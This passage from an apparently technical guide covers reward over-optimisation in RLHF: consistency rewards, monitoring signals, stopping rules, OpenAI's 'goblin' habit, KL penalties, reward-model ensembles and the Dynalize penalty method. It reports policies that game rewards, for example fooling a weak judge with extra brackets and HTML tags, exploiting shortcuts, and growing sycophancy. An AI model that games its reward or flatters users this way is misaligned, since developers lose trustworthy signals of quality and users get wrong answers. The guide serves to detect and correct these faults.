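In the second stage, a response also loses reward if the judge can't find clear verdicts on the options, so the model can't avoid a penalty by being vague.

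The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter policy. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the consistency:

| Subject | Training | Correct (%) | Consistent (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | None | 29.3 | 92.3 | 28.5 |
| Law | Correct answers only | 58.5 | 69.3 | 45.0 |
| Law | Two stages | 56.3 | 93.8 | 52.3 |
| Medicine | None | 49.4 | 88.7 | 42.5 |
| Medicine | Correct answers only | 63.6 | 81.3 | 57.8 |
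| Medicine | Two stages | 62.3 | 89.3 | 59.7 |

The consistency reward restored most or all of what the first kind of training had damaged, but lowered accuracy by one or two points. The full method, which also recombines answer options into new, harder questions, reached 54.4% for law and 63.3% for medicine in the last column.

In law, rewarding consistency removed most of the contradictions that had been a useful warning that an answer might be wrong, but it didn't reduce the number of wrong answers. After training on correct answers only, 878 of the 2,114 test responses were wrong, and 58% of those had consistent reasoning. After the full method, 922 were wrong, and 91% of those had consistent reasoning. A reader who trusted only the consistent responses would have been right 65% of the time with the first model and 58% with the second.

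Rewarding consistency can still be worthwhile. A lawyer can more easily check an argument that leads to its conclusion, and human reviewers found the new model's reasoning more coherent and more factually correct. But once training has rewarded consistency, a developer can no longer use it as an independent sign of quality.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the majority vote with a reward for consistency within each response. At each reasoning step, their method computes which candidate answer has the highest probability under the model. The reward is higher if this answer matches the response's final answer at more of the steps, and if the last mismatch comes early. Before training, the method separated right from wrong responses well. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the most probable answer matched the final one at an average of 82% of the steps in right responses and 24% in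 wrong ones.

The new reward performed about as well as majority voting on MATH-500, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78.4% with the new reward and 78.2% with voting. Zhang and colleagues report that the new reward remained a more reliable guide to correctness during training. However, a policy that picks an answer immediately and then argues for it would also receive the full reward for this kind of consistency. The method adds a bonus for unexpected steps, which should discourage this behaviour, but training lasted only one pass through the questions, which is a short test of whether it does.

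### Consistency training without a reward

All of the consistency objectives above are rewards in reinforcement learning. The seven methods that Africa and Mani tested are not. Five of them have a model produce its own training examples, and then fine-tune it on those examples:

- Sample three responses and keep the one the model is most confident in.
- Generate responses in three different ways and let a small ranking model choose.
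- Answer in three formats, and keep the response only if the ordinary format agrees with at least one of the others.
- Write a draft, then review and improve it.
- Write a response and attach the model's own score for it.

The other two use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. The first is the bias-augmented consistency training described earlier, and the second matches the model's internal activity on the two prompts instead of its responses.

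Africa and Mani fine-tuned 108 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults each, then applied the methods to them. Reward hacking became less common in 80% of runs with the two most effective methods. Broad bad behaviour, induced by fine-tuning on narrow material such as risky financial advice, fell in about three-quarters of runs with the best two methods. Reliance on misleading patterns in the data barely changed. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, so every method increased it more often than it reduced it.

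Africa and Mani think consistency training reinforces sycophancy because sycophancy is already steady. By the same logic, the training weakens faults that come and go. The way they created sycophancy makes it very stable. They trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right and the model confirmed it, then tested them with users who were wrong. "Yes, that's right" works as a reply to any problem in any format, so this sycophancy is close to a lazy policy before consistency training begins.

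For methods that choose the highest-scoring of several responses, they prove that if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show the fault, choosing by score makes the fault more common, and choosing from more responses makes it more common still. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its responses, and the method keeps the most confident of three. If the model is always more confident when it flatters, the kept response is flattering 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, of the time. If it is always less confident when it flatters, the figure is 0.6³, or 22%.

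A developer can check which case applies by plotting the fault against the score before training. In most of the experiments, scores had little connection with the faults, so the choice of response can't explain most of the changes. Fine-tuning on a single ordinary response per prompt also reduced reward hacking, which fits this conclusion. Selection and revision did, however, contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

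Sycophancy would also be a hard case for a majority-vote reward. If a user suggests a wrong answer and 60% of the rollouts accept it, that answer is rewarded, as in question B. These errors all favour the user's suggestion, so they don't cancel across a batch. Africa and Mani didn't test this with reinforcement learning. Their methods produced each set of examples once, whereas a majority-vote reward takes a new vote at every step, so the majority accepting the user's answer could keep growing.

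## Detecting and correcting over-optimisation during a run

A developer can't tell from the proxy reward alone when to stop training. In one run described in *What Broke & Why*, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Detecting this requires other measurements, made on the same prompts throughout the run.

### What to log

At regular intervals, the policy should answer a fixed set of prompts that training never uses. A developer can track seven things in these responses and in the training rollouts:

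| Signal | How to measure it | Warning pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Average score, with each component plotted separately | One easy component accounts for the rise |
| The trait, measured another way | Human ratings, or a different judge model with different instructions | It stays flat while the trait reward rises |
| General quality | Correct answers where they exist, otherwise blind comparisons with the starting model | It falls twice in a row |
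| KL divergence | Average log-probability ratio against the reference model | It jumps suddenly, or grows with no gain in quality |
| Response length | Median, and the longest tenth | Longer responses account for most of the rise in reward |
| Diversity | Number of different openings, themes and final answers | Responses to unrelated prompts become alike |
| Word frequencies | Share of responses containing each word, compared with the starting model | A word spreads to topics where it doesn't belong |

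KL divergence is a poor way to detect small habits. If an odd word appears in one in 1,000 responses before training and one in 50 afterwards, that twentyfold rise may add only 0.04 nats. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point about a sycophantic tone, which a policy can develop with little effect on its total divergence.

Counting words makes such habits easier to find. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies, one trained to write replies as a counsellor and the other to write short stories, each against a preference model. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

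The policy's written reasoning changed too, although the preference model didn't score it. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the story prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%, so it makes sense to count words in the reasoning as well.

Detecting a change in how often a rare word appears requires a large sample. If a word appears once per thousand responses and its frequency nearly triples, a test set of 1,000 responses will contain it about once before and three times after, which could easily be chance. Training rollouts provide a much larger sample, and the run generates them anyway. Each run by Baldo and colleagues produced about 100,000 of them.

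Two further signals come from the training process. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the length of the gradient rose as a policy began to exploit a weak judge. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the main direction in which a network's weights had moved by one point in training with the main direction by a later point. The similarity averaged about 0.8 out of 1 in a normal run and about 0.2 lower in a run that exploited a shortcut. Both findings come from small models, and the gradient can also spike when learning is going well, so a change in either signal is a better reason to read some responses than to end the run.

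### When to stop

A simple rule is to stop training after quality has fallen at two evaluations in a row, and keep the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on simulated training runs. Quality peaked and then fell in 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, and kept improving in the rest.

| Stopping rule | Declining runs caught (%) | Healthy runs stopped (%) |
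|---|---|---|
| Two falls in quality | 99.3 | 1.5 |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3 | 24.7 |
| Stop every run at 65% of its planned length | 100 | 64.5 |

The rule saved 24% of the planned computing time when runs were evaluated after every 5% of their planned length, but less than 1% when they were evaluated after every 30%. A version that waited for four falls almost never stopped a run, probably because quality peaked past the halfway point, when few evaluations remained.

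Real runs are likely to be harder to judge than the simulated healthy runs, which kept improving and so rarely showed two falls in a row. If quality is flat and only random noise moves the score, three consecutive scores will be in falling order one time in six, and a series of ten will include such a sequence 77% of the time. A developer can guard against these false alarms by requiring a minimum fall, or by sampling new responses from the same checkpoints before deciding.

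A small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop training, as a set of about 174 did for Shafayat and colleagues. With one response per problem and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error for a set that size is about 3.8 percentage points, which is small enough to catch a collapse but not a slow decline of 2 or 3 points. In *What Broke &amp; Why*, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500 samples.

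Traits such as playfulness have no correct answers, so people have to compare each checkpoint's responses with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Developers can save money by using a stronger judge model for most checkpoints and people for the few that matter most.

Some patterns justify stopping before a second fall:

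- The reward and the KL divergence jump together, as they did when the policy trained by Shafayat and colleagues collapsed.
- Responses to unrelated prompts converge on one answer, theme or opening.
- The trait reward keeps rising, but people no longer see more of the trait. Further training then moves the policy without improving it.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score makes that score less trustworthy. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. A final test therefore needs prompts and ratings that were not used to stop the run or choose the checkpoint.

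### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that developed gradually, without a sharp drop in any evaluation score. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions for the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI used a reward to encourage this style during training.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, increases that didn't seem alarming at the time.

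The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

To find out what training had rewarded, OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words.

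This comparison alone doesn't prove that the words raised the score, because outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the output again would test whether the word itself made the difference. OpenAI doesn't report such a test, though it concludes that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

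The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked outputs with and without the instructions during training and found that mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion in both. It concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training. A proportional rise is easy to miss when a word is rare, because the count is still small after it doubles.

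Reused outputs then reinforced the habit. Developers often fine-tune a model on responses from earlier training, and OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model trained on such examples mentions goblins more often, and some of its responses can end up in the next set of examples. The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

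OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. It had to change both the reward and the data, because the model would have kept learning the habit from any old examples left in the data, and the reward, if kept, would have produced new ones.

The fix came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions, which changed the model's behaviour in that product without removing what it had learned.

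### A stronger KL penalty

Increasing β, the weight of the KL penalty, is the easiest correction to try because it needs no new labels or reward model. But it weakens the reward's good effects along with its bad ones. Suppose a real improvement raises a response's score by 1 point and an exploit raises it by 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the improved response over an unimproved one by 2.7, and those of the exploit by 7.4. At β = 2, the multipliers are 1.6 and 2.7. The exploit spreads less but still gains more than the improvement does. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed proxy without repairing it.

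How much the penalty helps depends on how easy the reward is to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen models with and without the penalty. One test compared chat responses with reference responses, and two others used school mathematics problems. A program checked the answers in one mathematics test, while a weak judge model scored them in the other. Policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags.

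| Training | Chat, win rate (%) | Mathematics, program as checker (%) | Mathematics, weak judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 44.2 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty made almost no difference when the program checked answers, but it prevented a collapse when the weak judge did. The mathematics columns show accuracy after training, so stopping early would also have saved part of the run without the KL penalty.

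Gradient regularisation is an alternative to keeping the policy near its starting point. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective, which steers training away from places where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply. The idea is that exploits are often fragile. For example, a judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with one strange layout and low marks to the same answer laid out slightly differently.

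Some exploits are not fragile, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour those. Deng and colleagues may have found such a case when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a shortcut built into the prompts. Gradient regularisation delayed the exploit, but after two passes through the data the true reward had fallen to zero, as it had with ordinary training. Both runs used a small KL penalty.

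Deng and colleagues then restricted each update to the main directions in which the weights had moved during brief supervised training on clean examples. This kept the true reward between 0.51 and 0.53. The method needs clean examples of the task, and the work is preliminary, covering one model and one kind of shortcut.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Another approach is to lower a response's score when the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways:

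mean = average of the scores

worst case = lowest score

uncertainty-weighted = average − λ × variance of the scores.

Suppose all five models give an ordinary response 2 points, while a strange one gets 4, 4, 4, 0.5 and 0. The strange response has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2. Under the worst-case rule it loses, because its lowest score is 0 and the ordinary response's is 2. Its variance is 3.4, so with λ = 0.5 its uncertainty-weighted score is 2.5 − 1.7 = 0.8, which is also below the ordinary response's 2.

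The experiments used the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and a quarter of the labels made wrong to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, neither of the two cautious rules led to over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, but the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it, and a β of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final true reward.

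An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members disagree. If the labelled comparisons favour goblins, all five models will probably learn to favour them, and even the lowest score will be high. Training the members on different data or from different base models should help more than adding further copies.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use one reward model and estimate how unfamiliar each response is. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical responses. It predicts poorly on unusual ones, so its error serves as a warning:

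cautious score = reward − λ × (prediction error)².

They tested the method with best-of-n, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Test | Reward alone (%) | Reward with penalty (%) | Penalty alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
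| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The second network was trained only on responses to GSM8K questions, but it also helped on the other two tests. On those two, using the penalty without the reward model gave the best results. A developer can run the same comparison, and if the penalty does better alone than with the reward, the reward model needs replacing.

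Part of the gain may come from formatting. In the researchers' example, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favoured a short, correct one that followed it. The method could also discourage a new trait. If the second network learns from a model that is rarely playful, it will penalise playful responses as unfamiliar, so its training responses should include good examples of the trait. Yu and colleagues tested only best-of-n, so it is unclear whether a policy trained against the cautious score would learn to exploit the second network too.

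### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues (October 2026) correct the reward while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the preference model and adds a changing list of penalties:

1. Every five training steps, a strong language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores. The prompt tells it which ones scored above the average for their group.
2. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring rollouts and describes any new one as a penalty, provided that it finds the habit in responses to at least two prompts.
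3. A second check discards the penalty if the list already covers that behaviour. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller judge model checks every rollout against the whole list in a single call.
5. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled rollout triggers it.

The reward becomes

preference model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

The strong model works in the background, so training doesn't wait for it. Judging every rollout does add to the cost.

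The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each task. They measured quality with MindEval, which rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which rates stories from 0 to 100. "End" is the average over steps 150 to 200:

| Task | Training | Quality at peak | Quality at end | Preference model's score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
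| Counselling | Preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Preference model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Dynalize scored lower than the other runs on the preference model and higher on quality in both tasks. Early stopping alone wouldn't have matched it, since its quality scores near the end were still higher than the other runs' peaks. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged quality, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judge models rated the counselling sessions with the same result.

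Dynalize generated 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The counselling penalties covered habits such as asking several questions at once, offering a menu of options and opening with filler. Without penalties, over 90% of the final counselling replies showed at least one of these habits. The average was more than four per reply without penalties and below two with Dynalize. The MindEval score for sounding natural rather than formulaic improved the most, from 2.52 to 3.66.

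The timing of a penalty matters because training compares rollouts within a group. If all 16 rollouts for a prompt begin with "Okay", a 0.5-point penalty lowers every score and the average equally, so it has no effect. If just one begins differently, it gains 0.47 points relative to the average. Once a habit has reached every response, correcting it therefore calls for returning to an earlier checkpoint or fine-tuning on new examples.

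Dynalize can't prevent a habit from appearing, because it works only from rollouts that already show it. It may also penalise good behaviour. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations of why a technique works, so a patient who would benefit from such an explanation may not get one. A developer should read each new penalty, which takes a minute or two, before it affects many updates.

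### Retraining on fresh rollouts

Retraining the reward model on the exploits seems like a more permanent solution, and Baldo and colleagues tested it for counselling. They paired training rollouts that triggered no penalties with rollouts from the same prompts that triggered at least one, and added the resulting pairs, about 15,000, to the original 30,000.

Retraining the reward model barely changed its accuracy on the test set, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. When a new policy was trained against it, quality again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Dynalize, running with the new model, wrote mostly different penalties because the policy had found new exploits. Adding these evolving penalties again gave better quality than using the retrained reward model alone.

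The way the researchers built the pairs may have limited the benefit. Each preferred response had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new pairs could pass on any of the old model's biases that the penalties didn't cover. Nobody labelled the fresh rollouts independently. New human labels might have corrected more, though repeated updates didn't prevent over-optimisation in the earlier study.

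Written penalties are quicker and cheaper within a single run, but retraining the reward model is still worthwhile when a developer will use it for many runs, because it removes the known faults for all of them.

### Deciding what to change

When a warning sign appears, the developer should pause the run, save its rollouts and go back to the best checkpoint. The fault may lie in a reward, in the weights that balance the rewards (including β), or in the data. Three tests, in this order, help to find it:

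1. **Does a reward favour the habit?** Compare the scores of responses to the same prompt with and without it, one reward component at a time. Then edit the habit into some responses and out of others. If the scores follow the edits, the reward is at fault.
2. **Do the rewards conflict?** If each component scores responses sensibly but one improves at the expense of another, the weights are at fault.
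3. **Was the habit there already?** If no component favours it, count how often it occurs in the starting model and the fine-tuning examples. Run this test even if a reward is at fault, because a habit can have two causes, as the goblins did.

| Symptom | Likely fault | First correction to try |
|---|---|---|
| The trait reward rises but people see no more of the trait | Reward | Rewrite the criteria, or penalise what the policy does instead |
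| A word, opening or layout spreads, and adding it raises the score | Reward | Add a penalty, then include the exploit when retraining the reward model |
| People see more of the trait than they want | Reward | Define the right amount instead of rewarding more |
| The trait improves while correct answers become rarer | Weights | Give the trait reward only to correct answers, or lower its weight |
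| Many small faults appear as KL divergence grows, with no single cause | Weights | Raise β or stop earlier |
| The habit was common before reinforcement learning | Data | Filter or replace the fine-tuning examples |
| The habit returns after a reward has been fixed | Data | Search for reused outputs from earlier models |
| Every rollout for a prompt shows the habit | Data, once the reward is fixed | Return to an earlier checkpoint, or fine-tune on responses without it |

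After the repair, the same measurements should show the habit declining both on prompts where the trait reward applies and on prompts where it doesn't. The developer should also check any newer model already in training, since it may have started from the old data, as GPT-5.5 did.
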